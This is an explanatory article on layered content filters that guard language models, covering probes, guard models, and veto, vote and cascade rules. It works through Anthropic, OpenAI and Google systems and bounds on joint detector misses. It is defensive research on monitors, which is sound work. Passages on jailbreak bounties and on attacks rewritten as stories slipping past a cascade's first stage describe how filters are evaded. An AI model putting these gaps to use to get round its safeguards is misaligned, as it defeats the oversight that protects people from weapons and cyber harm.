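# Layered AI content filters: diverse detectors, conservative risk bounds and three-valued monitors

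## What a layered content filter is

A layered content filter is a set of automatic checks that look for harmful material in users' requests, an AI model's answers, or the model's internal computation. Companies that run large language models use these filters mainly against requests for practical help with serious harms such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. "Layered" means that several checks operate at once, in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

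A detector is any component that scores or labels a request, a response or a model's internal state as harmful or not. A stack is the set of detectors around one model and the rule that combines their outputs. A detector makes a miss when it fails to flag a harmful item, and raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless one. A joint miss happens when every detector in the stack misses the same harmful item.

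Filters work alongside a second safeguard, training the model itself to refuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain why Google DeepMind went beyond refusal training for its Gemini models. They judge that current training methods are not robust enough for a developer to rely on them alone.

### Where detectors sit

The earliest possible layer is an input detector, which reads the user's prompt before the model starts to answer. If it correctly identifies a harmful request, the harmful text is never generated. But it can use only the prompt, and harmful and harmless prompts can be hard to tell apart. Kramár and colleagues studied cyber misuse, where harmful prompts closely resemble network defenders' questions and somewhat resemble everyday coding requests.

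An output detector reads the response, often piece by piece as the model writes, and can cut an answer off in the middle. However, some harmful answers look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, a detector that reads the response together with the prompt. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against an older system with separate input and output detectors, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. These are rates of about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries, though the second is rough because it rests on only two events. The new system also judged outputs with a larger model, using about 50% more compute, so some of the gain may come from the model's size rather than the added context.

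A detector can also monitor a language model's internal computations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. These carry information about what the text means, and a small program can learn to recognize the patterns that go with harmful content. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal security standard for AI developers, argues that such detectors can often be harder to get around than text filters, because they depend on how the model processes the response and not only on the response's wording. They still need to be calibrated and validated.

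### Kinds of detector

The simplest detectors are fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden strings, patterns that match credit card numbers, and checks that an input has the right format. Developers can read a rule and know exactly when it will fire, but it covers only what its author thought to include. Toolkits such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let developers script how a conversation may proceed and attach further checks. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that many of these checks are learned from data and make errors of their own.

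A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm. OpenAI's Moderation service is a well-known example. Ramnauth and colleagues say its fixed list of categories and finite set of labels leave gaps for subtle harms and for languages with little training data.

A guard model is a whole language model used for the same sorting job. Meta's Llama Guard is one, as is Anthropic's exchange classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small Claude model. Developers can also skip the extra training and instruct a general model to judge each request, as Kramár and colleagues did with several versions of Gemini for comparison. Trained classifiers and guard models overlap (Llama Guard is both), but they differ in cost. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could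 double the cost.

Probes are much cheaper, because the model has already computed the activations that they read. A linear probe, the simplest sort, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w the list of weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one that can be read as a probability. The formula gives each token a score, and the designer has to decide how to combine the scores. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one unusual token could not get a whole exchange flagged. Averaging over an entire prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless document. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues designed therefore use only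 the highest-scoring token or short window.

A probe takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a separate guard model, though estimates of the difference depend on how it is measured. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a pass through a small separate model needs 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), citing earlier work, puts the gap between a probe and a separate language-model monitor at about six orders of magnitude.

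A detector that takes little compute to run may not be equally accurate on all benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes on one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that reached an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. F1 combines the share of harmful items a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A gap this large is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure given without a description of the test data.

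### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

Most detectors give each item a score that rises with the apparent likelihood of harm, and flag the item if its score is above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

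This section and later ones illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example. Three detectors, A, B and C, guard one model in a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The first two columns of figures are assumptions, and the others are calculated from them.

| Detector (invented) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
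|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| B | 4% | 0.5% | 96 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 90 | about 20,000 | 0.4% |

Detector A looks good on paper, with 95% of harmful requests caught and 99% of harmless ones left alone. Yet of every 106 requests that it flags, about 105 are harmless. The cause is the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, which is 0.01% here. One per cent of a very large group is a much bigger number than 95% of a very small one. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

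share of flags that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

For half of A's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its current rate. The same formula shows why benchmark scores such as F1 can mislead. If half the items in a test set are harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate barely lowers the score, but on live traffic the same detector's wrong flags would far outnumber its correct ones.

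Developers therefore tend to set the false-alarm rate first and accept whatever miss rate results. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a detector would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Over one month of Anthropic's real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for an earlier generation. Neither figure is strictly a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how many of the flagged queries were harmful, but harmful requests are so rare that the flag rate and the false-alarm rate can hardly differ much.

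In a cascade, a flag from the first detector sends the item to a second, more careful detector rather than leading directly to a refusal, so a far higher false-alarm rate is acceptable at the first step.

### Defence in depth, from reactors to language models

The idea of stacking imperfect protections is much older than AI. Its name, "defence in depth", comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Defense in Depth*). Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1950s. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, cites an official 1957 US study, according to which even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless two further lines of defence also failed.

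*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes what was by then a settled scheme of five levels. Careful design prevents faults, control systems catch the faults that still occur, safety systems contain an accident, accident management limits a severe one, and emergency services protect people outside the plant. Each level acts when the one before it fails. The agency called the independence of the levels a key element of the scheme. It gave special attention to fire, flooding and earthquakes because one such event can both cause an accident and disable the response to it.

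Drouin distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse. Redundancy means several components for one job, for example two pumps instead of one. Independence means the pumps have separate pipes and stand in separate rooms. Diversity means they work on different principles, for example one driven by an electric motor and the other by steam. A plant with two identical pumps has redundancy, but a design flaw in that type of pump will stop both.

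This distinction became urgent with software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs and the same input can trigger them in both at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* warned that software errors could defeat the redundancy built into the hardware in this way. Preckshot (1994), in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, gave the commission a procedure for finding such shared weak points in computer-based systems. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, described diversity as a protection against uncertainty that engineers use more when they know less about how a system might fail or when the consequences would be worse.

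The argument for using several detectors around an AI model is similar. An input detector can't check the model's answer, and the user's question may be unavailable to an output detector. A classifier can recognise only the categories in its training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones. The *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore recommends monitoring activations and filtering both inputs and outputs, and advises against relying on text filters alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that developers are adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring. Content filters are one part of this approach.

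The nuclear comparison makes AI filters look better than they are in one respect. A flood disables pumps by accident, but people who want harmful answers deliberately search for inputs that will get through a whole stack of filters, and they can keep trying. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find new methods.

### SAGE, a design that joins the parts

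In *SAGE*, a preprint of July 2026, Mahdi Eslamimehr of Quandary Peak Research tries to turn this general strategy into a precise design. Fixed rules handle exact prohibitions, while separately trained models score each request for six kinds of harm, from cyberattack to harassment. For each kind, the system keeps the highest score from any detector, so one high score is enough to trigger caution. The system uses these scores to estimate how likely various degrees of danger are. Because that estimate may be wrong, it considers a range of plausible probabilities and computes for each possible response its robust risk, the largest expected harm anywhere in that range. It rules out any response whose robust risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, however useful that response would be. Convenience, privacy and delay count only in choosing among the remaining responses. After the model has written its answer,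 an independent checker examines it. Meanwhile, a monitor follows the sequence of events and reports whether each safety rule is certainly satisfied, certainly violated or not yet decided. One such rule forbids passing information to outsiders without valid authorisation and human approval.

Most of this has not been built. Eslamimehr states that the production detectors, traffic controls and rollback machinery are specifications, and that his software identified no users and controlled no traffic. He built a benchmark and two small formal models of the control logic, with nine and eight states. The benchmark tested how ten commercial models answer prompts, not how well SAGE's detectors work. His mathematical results hold if their assumptions do, and he leaves it to an operator to measure the detectors' miss rates and the chance that something disables several detectors together.

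## Three ways to combine detectors: veto, vote and cascade

A stack can combine its detectors in three basic ways. Under a veto rule, the stack blocks an item if any detector flags it. Under a vote, it blocks an item only if a minimum number of detectors flag it, such as two out of three. In a cascade, a later detector checks an item only if an earlier one has flagged it, and in the simplest form the stack blocks the item only if every stage flags it.

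The choice of rule greatly affects how many harmful requests get through. Suppose the errors of the invented detectors A, B and C are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the probability of an error by another. They then let through 0.02% of harmful requests under a veto, and almost 18% if all three must agree to block a request.

### Misses and false alarms under a veto or a vote

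A veto blocks a request if any of the three detectors flags it. Adding a detector, with the others unchanged, can therefore never raise the miss rate (the share of harmful requests that get through) or lower the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that are blocked).

A, B and C wrongly flag 1%, 0.5% and 2% of harmless requests. The veto stack blocks everything that C flags, so its false-alarm rate is at least 2%. It is at most 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5%, which happens if no two detectors ever flag the same harmless request. With independent errors the rate is

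1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98) = 3.47%

which is almost the maximum. Independence is what a designer hopes for in misses, but for false alarms it is close to the worst case. Out of a million requests, the veto would block between about 20,000 and 35,000 harmless ones in order to catch at least 96 of the 100 harmful ones.

A two-of-three vote blocks a harmless request only if two detectors are wrong about it, so one oversensitive detector can't cause a refusal by itself. The price is that a harmful request gets through if any two detectors miss it. With a, b and c for the three miss rates, and independent errors, the chance of that is

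ab + ac + bc − 2abc

Requests that all three detectors miss appear in each of the three products but should count only once, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts. With miss rates of 5%, 4% and 10%, the result is 0.2% + 0.5% + 0.4% − 0.04% = 1.06%.

Shared errors can make this much worse. Take 1,000 harmful requests, of which C misses 100. Suppose A misses 50 of those 100, and B misses 40 of the other 50. The individual miss rates are the same as before, but two detectors now miss the same request in 90 cases, so the vote lets through 9%, more than A or B would alone. This is the maximum for these miss rates, because a request passes the vote only if A or B misses it, and together they miss only 90. The same arrangement is the best case for a veto, which would catch all 1,000 requests because none escapes all three detectors.

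| Rule (invented example) | Harmful requests that pass: independent errors | Possible range | Harmless requests blocked: independent errors | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: any one flag blocks | 0.02% | 0% to 4% | 3.47% | 2% to 3.5% |
| Vote: two flags block | 1.06% | 0% to 9% | 0.035% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Unanimity: all three must flag | 17.9% | 10% to 19% | 0.0001% | 0% to 0.5% |

Because harmful requests are rare, the rules on the right-hand side of the table look attractive. If errors are independent, the veto blocks about 34,600 harmless requests, and only 0.3% of its blocks are correct. The vote blocks about 350 harmless requests, and 22% of its blocks are correct. Unanimity blocks about one harmless request in the million, but lets through 18 of the 100 harmful ones. Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since a harmless question about toxic chemicals may well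 trigger several detectors at once. In the worst case, the vote would block about 15,000 harmless requests rather than 350.

### How false alarms accumulate

For k detectors that each have false-alarm rate f, a veto's false-alarm rate lies between f and k times f, and with independent errors it is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With three detectors, an operator can guarantee a total rate of at most 0.1% by holding each one to about 0.033%. This requires higher thresholds, so each detector misses more. A fair comparison between a single detector and a veto stack therefore holds the total false-alarm rate fixed. Otherwise, part of the stack's higher catch rate comes simply from flagging more content.

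SAGE keeps the highest score for each kind of harm. This rule is a veto if all detectors share one threshold, because the highest score exceeds that threshold exactly when at least one detector's score does. If their thresholds differ, the rule and a veto can give different results. Suppose detector A flags anything above 0.4, while detector C scores everything higher and flags only above 0.7. If a request gets 0.5 from A and 0.6 from C, its highest score is 0.6, so a common threshold of 0.65 would let it pass even though A flagged it.

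Eslamimehr closes this gap by also requiring every mandatory detector to pass its own "signed threshold", a value fixed in the digitally signed record that authorises a release. If this requirement applies to each item, as the context suggests, any mandatory detector can veto an item at its own threshold.

Taking the highest score also biases the result upwards. SAGE assumes calibrated scores, where a score of 0.3 means that about 30% of such items are harmful. But if several calibrated scores each contain some random error, the highest will tend to be too high. This bias is cautious, but it adds false alarms. Making more comparisons adds them too. Three detectors scoring six kinds of harm make 18 comparisons per request. If each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the total could reach 1.8%, which would flag about 18,000 harmless requests in the running example instead of 1,000.

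Repeated checks over time have the same effect. A detector that checks an answer as the model writes it can raise a false alarm at any token, and one flag ends the answer. The operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate over whole conversations, because even a tiny rate per token may interrupt many answers.

### Why a cascade adds misses

In a simple two-stage cascade, a harmful request gets through if the first detector misses it, because the second never sees it. It also gets through if the first flags it and the second then clears it. With m₁ for the first detector's miss rate and m₂ for the second's miss rate on the harmful requests that the first has flagged, the cascade's miss rate is

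m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

This is always at least m₁. It is also at least the second detector's miss rate over all harmful requests, because the cascade blocks nothing that the second detector would clear. So a simple cascade misses at least as many harmful requests as its worse stage would alone. With A first and B second, it misses between 5% and 9% of them, or 8.8% if the detectors' errors are independent. A veto by the same two detectors would miss at most 4%, since it blocks everything B catches.

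The guarantee that a stack is never worse than its best detector therefore applies only to the veto. SAGE's bounds on joint misses assume that the system fails only if every detector fails. In a cascade, one detector's failure is enough to make the system fail, so an operator who multiplied A's and B's miss rates to get 0.2% would underestimate the true rate by a factor of more than 40.

Designers accept this because the first stage can be very sensitive. Suppose they lower A's threshold until it misses only 1% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones. A veto would then block a tenth of all traffic. The cascade instead sends that tenth to B, so the more expensive detector runs on only a tenth of the traffic. It misses between 4% and 5% of harmful requests and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless ones. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes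 on a share e of requests, the average cost per request is c₁ + e·c₂.

B's error rates on ordinary traffic are a poor guide to its performance in the cascade, because the harmless requests that reach it are the ones A flagged, and those are probably harder than average. If B wrongly flagged its usual 0.5% of them, the cascade would block only 0.05% of all harmless requests. If all of B's usual false alarms were among them, the cascade would block 0.5%. An operator therefore has to test B on items that A has actually sent on.

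### Anthropic's move from a veto to a cascade

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a veto in which one classifier reads the prompt, another scores the answer at every token, and either can stop the exchange. When both detectors are strict, a veto can refuse too much. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, though it was also hard to break. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

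Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from these attempts. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. So the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that had got past the model and the input classifier. That fraction is more informative than the output classifier's overall accuracy, because a new layer in a veto stack helps only by stopping attacks that the others miss.

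For a later version, the team chose the two thresholds together, searching for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false-alarm rate under a set of limits. This system covered chemical weapons. Its refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model without classifiers, and it used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked over 95% of attack attempts of kinds left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions than the average over all traffic shows.

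The system also has to carry out a veto. In the prototype, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 tokens of a harmful answer after the output classifier had correctly flagged it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the veto with a cascade. Their first version used two guard models. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the first stage accounts for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, matching the share they report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than running their exchange classifier on everything. A newer second-stage model and better engineering would have given a threefold saving even without the cascade.

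Their final design uses a probe as its first stage. The probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score

The second stage is a weighted vote on logits, the natural logarithms of the odds p/(1 − p). Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the guard model gives 0.2. Their logits are about 2.2 and −1.4, and the weighted sum is 0.58, which corresponds to a probability of 0.64. With a threshold of 0.7 the exchange goes through, although a veto at the same threshold would have blocked it. The guard model has no effect when the probe's score stays too low to trigger it.

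The system finally flagged only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passed on. If the probe had blocked those exchanges itself, the service would have refused 5.5% of all traffic instead of 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with costs relative to the oldest:

| Anthropic system | Rule | Relative compute | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found / test queries |
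|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Veto | 100% | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | One detector | 150% | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two guard models | Cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | Cascade with weighted vote | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The savings are very large and the last system appears to be the safest, but the evidence that it is safest is thin. If the first and last systems were equally hard to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the test questions and rewards changed between rounds. Outside the reward programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two guard models, with considerable effort and automated tools.

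The comparison doesn't show that cascades miss less than vetoes, either, because Anthropic changed the detectors as well as the rule for combining them, switching to exchange classifiers for the cascades.

### OpenAI's and Google's cascades

In July 2025, OpenAI described a two-stage biology monitor in the system card (safety report) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. A fast classifier decides whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower model that reasons before it answers decides whether the text falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI reported that the first stage caught 96.0% of relevant items (its recall) and that 73.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). The second stage had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%.

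The two recall figures come from different kinds of test. OpenAI tested the first stage on text resembling ordinary traffic, where the task was to recognise biology of any kind. It tested the second on deliberately difficult cases, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version. If both figures applied to the same harmful requests, the cascade would miss between 16.2% and 20.2% of them. The cascade's actual recall on harmful requests could be better or worse than this range implies, and only testing both stages on the same items would show which.

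In a cascade, a text that the topic classifier wrongly passes never reaches the reasoning model. OpenAI's statement that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection" is therefore not quite accurate. But the cascade runs several times in each turn, on the user's message, on the agent's calls to outside tools and on the final answer, so a harmful exchange missed at one point can still be caught at another. The overall design is thus a veto whose members are cascades. The bounds for a veto apply if the operator treats each cascade as one detector and measures its overall miss rate.

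The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested at Google applies two thresholds to a probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and blocks those that score above the upper one. Only requests that score in between go to a prompted language model. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that score in the low band, plus the share that score in the middle band and are cleared by the language model.

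This version can do better than either of its parts. As an invented example, suppose 2% of harmful requests fall in the low band, 8% in the middle and 90% in the high band, and the language model misses a tenth of those it checks. The cascade misses 2% + 0.8% = 2.8% of harmful requests. The language model alone might miss 4%, because it would also make errors on requests that the probe would have blocked. But when the probe gives a harmless request a high score and blocks it, the language model can't reverse the decision.

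Kramár and colleagues found a similar result with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model. Their weighted error counts false alarms in ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. Flash alone scored 2.04% and the chosen probe 2.64%. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is tentative, but this matters little given the size of the saving.

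The error rates behind the weighted average also vary widely between types of attack. On one set of existing jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%. On attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. In a cascade, a story that puts the probe's score in the low band gets through even if Flash would have recognised it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but the results for the cascade come from test sets, not live traffic.

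### More recent changes

OpenAI's newer models keep the two-stage monitor and add detectors that read activations. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by the security company NeuralTrust, these detectors run while the model writes. If the activations suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. This is another cascade, and a false alarm at the first stage delays the answer briefly.

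OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rates as a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals, and Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets a stricter limit on what the model will help with for accounts it considers riskier, which amounts to using a lower threshold where the base rate is probably higher. It warns that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

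External tests of complete systems show large differences between companies. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers attacked each model together with all its safeguards, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the combination rule and how much from the quality of the detectors or the model's refusal training.

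### Is there a free lunch?

Every rule discussed so far trades one kind of error for another. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize more generally that any attempt to block more harmful content will make a system less useful or less convenient, through false alarms, poorer answers or delay. They tested 22 configurations without combining any of them. Five were open-source detectors, five were commercial services, and the other twelve paired each of four general language models with three sets of instructions: a simple list of forbidden topics, a detailed version with definitions, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

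Each configuration faced five collections of attacks and five of mostly ordinary or merely alarming-looking prompts. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmful and harmless items according to how many of each a collection contains. A selection shows the pattern:

| Detector | Harmless but alarming prompts (PHTest) | Popular ChatGPT prompts | WildJailbreak attacks | Advanced jailbreaks | Seconds per attack prompt |
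|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.785 | 0.994 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple | 0.963 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed | 0.957 | 0.998 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 0.821 | 0.972 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 1.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.895 | 0.988 | 8.59 |

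Azure looks perfect on harmless prompts because it flags few prompts of any kind. Bedrock catches nearly all the advanced jailbreaks but scores very poorly on the popular prompts. F1 doesn't directly show how many harmless prompts a detector blocks. If a collection contains only harmless prompts and a detector passes a share s of them, its weighted F1 is 2s/(1 + s). If the popular prompts are all harmless, Bedrock's score of 0.112 would mean that it blocked about 94% of them. That share is so high that the settings may be partly responsible.

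The three rows for Gemini only partly support the hypothesis. Going from detailed instructions to step-by-step reasoning involved a trade-off. Scores on attacks rose a little, but the time tripled and the score on alarming-looking prompts fell from 0.957 to 0.821. By the same formula, false alarms rose from about 8% to about 30%. Going from simple to detailed instructions, however, involved almost no trade-off, since it improved the scores on all five collections of attacks and lowered no score on the harmless collections by more than 0.006.

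The hypothesis holds when an operator adjusts the threshold of a single detector, but switching to a better detector can reduce both kinds of error. Cunningham and colleagues' newer systems cost less to run, refused less traffic than the oldest one and had fewer known vulnerabilities per query. OpenAI likewise claims, based on its own assessment, that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

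The study's numbers also call for some caution because Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which makes two of the detectors they tested. One of the two got a perfect score on a set of long prompts that the researchers had collected themselves.

The results show why the rule for combining detectors should depend on which detectors are combined. A veto rule that let either Azure or Bedrock block a prompt would catch at least as many attacks as Bedrock alone, but would also block at least as many of the popular prompts. Requiring both to agree would remove most of those false alarms but also most of the protection, because Azure misses nearly all the advanced jailbreaks. The rule also affects delay. A veto that includes Claude's step-by-step check takes more than eight seconds to clear any request. In a cascade whose first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to that check, it would add less than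 half a second on average, though users whose requests it examined would still wait more than eight seconds.

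## How likely it is that every detector misses

Three hypothetical detectors, A, B and C, miss 5%, 4% and 10% of harmful requests. How often all three miss the same request also depends on how much their misses overlap. Eslamimehr proves three upper bounds on this joint miss rate, each under a different assumption about the overlap. For A, B and C, the bounds are 4%, 0.02% and 1.02%.

The bounds apply to a veto but not to a simple cascade. They require an upper limit ε on each detector's miss rate.

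### Any dependence: the smallest miss rate

Suppose an operator knows nothing about the overlap. Every request that all three detectors miss is also a request that B misses. The joint miss rate therefore can't exceed B's miss rate of 4%, and by the same argument it can't exceed A's or C's. For k detectors,

P(all miss) ≤ the smallest of ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ

An operator who knows only the individual miss rates can't derive a better bound. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of systems built from several AI components, proves the matching result for the chance that all components work, by constructing a case that reaches the limit. The same construction works for misses. Suppose each harmful request has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and A misses everything above 0.95, B everything above 0.96 and C everything above 0.90. Each detector then has its stated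 miss rate, and all three miss the 4% of requests above 0.96.

A fourth detector lowers this bound only if its miss rate is below 4%. Five more detectors that each miss 5% would leave it unchanged.

### Independence: the product

If the misses are independent, the bound is far lower. Of a million harmful requests, A misses 50,000. B misses 4% of those, or 2,000, and C misses 10% of those 2,000, or 200, so the joint miss rate is 0.02%.

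The calculation rests on a rule that holds for any three events:

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A does) × P(C misses, given that A and B do)

If the detectors miss independently, the operator can replace the last two factors with B's and C's ordinary miss rates. The bound is then ε₁ε₂ε₃, or the product of all k limits for k detectors.

In the running example, 100 of every million requests are harmful. Under the 4% bound, at most four harmful requests get through per million requests, while the product gives one per fifty million. The product is lower only because it assumes that B and C do as well on requests that have already fooled another detector as on harmful requests in general. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". He expects detectors to fail together if they share training data, a base model, a list of forbidden topics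 or servers.

### A common cause: γ plus the product

Eslamimehr's remaining bound is a compromise. It allows for an event X, the common-cause event, during which the detectors may all fail together, and assumes independence the rest of the time. It has three premises:

- X is present for at most a share γ of harmful requests.
- When X is absent, the detectors' misses are independent.
- When X is absent, each detector's miss rate is at most its limit ε.

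The premises are silent about what happens while X is present. The proof splits the joint miss rate into two parts:

P(all miss) = P(X) × P(all miss, given X) + P(not X) × P(all miss, given not X)

The chance that all detectors miss during X is unknown, but no probability is greater than 1. When X is absent, independence limits the chance to the product. The total is therefore at most P(X) + (1 − P(X))ε₁ε₂ε₃. Since the product is at most 1, this expression never falls as P(X) rises, so putting in the upper limit γ is safe:

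P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ)ε₁ε₂ε₃

With γ at 1%, the bound for A, B and C is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0002, or 1.02%. This is 51 times the 0.02% for independent detectors, and the common cause accounts for 98% of it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, divides the risk in the same way for two protective barriers and also concludes that even a small common cause can dominate the chance that both fail if the barriers are individually reliable.

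The table shows what happens as the stack grows. Detector D is a fourth invented detector that misses 5% of harmful requests.

| Stack | Any dependence | Independence | Common cause, γ = 1% | Common cause, γ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4% | 0.2% | 1.20% | 0.30% |
| A, B and C | 4% | 0.02% | 1.02% | 0.12% |
| A, B, C and D | 4% | 0.001% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

With γ at 1%, going from two detectors to four lowers the bound from 1.20% to 1.00%. Keeping two detectors and cutting γ to 0.1% lowers it to 0.30%.

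### Why more detectors can't bring the bound below γ

Each extra detector makes the product smaller, but the term γ stays. An operator who wants to certify, or prove from the premises, that the joint miss rate is at most some target δ needs

ε₁ε₂…εₖ ≤ (δ − γ) / (1 − γ)

For a target of 1.01% and γ of 1%, the right-hand side is about 0.0101%. The product for A, B and C is 0.02%, which is too high, but adding D is enough to meet the target. For a target of 0.5%, the right-hand side is negative, so no number of detectors can meet the target. Eslamimehr takes this as the formal argument for building detectors that differ in vendor, training data and kind of input.

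Nuclear regulators apply a similar limit. In *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that a plant can't keep claiming higher reliability just by adding redundant equipment. The operator has to apply a limit, called a "common cause cut-off", and justify it.

The limit is on what the operator can prove, and the true joint miss rate may be lower. The bound is exact only in the worst case, where X is present for the full share γ and every detector misses everything during it. If all three detectors missed the same request only half the time during X, the joint miss rate would be about 0.52%, even with X present for 1% of harmful requests.

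An operator can also prove more by testing the detectors while X is present. The joint miss rate during X can't exceed the smallest individual miss rate during X. If C misses no more than 20% of harmful requests in those conditions, the bound for the stack falls to

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.0002 = 0.22%

although γ hasn't changed. Eslamimehr writes that when γ exceeds the target, only reducing γ helps. This is right for his premises, which leave the detectors' behaviour during X completely open, but a test during X adds a premise. A detector built to keep working in a known emergency can therefore be worth more than several that are excellent in normal conditions.

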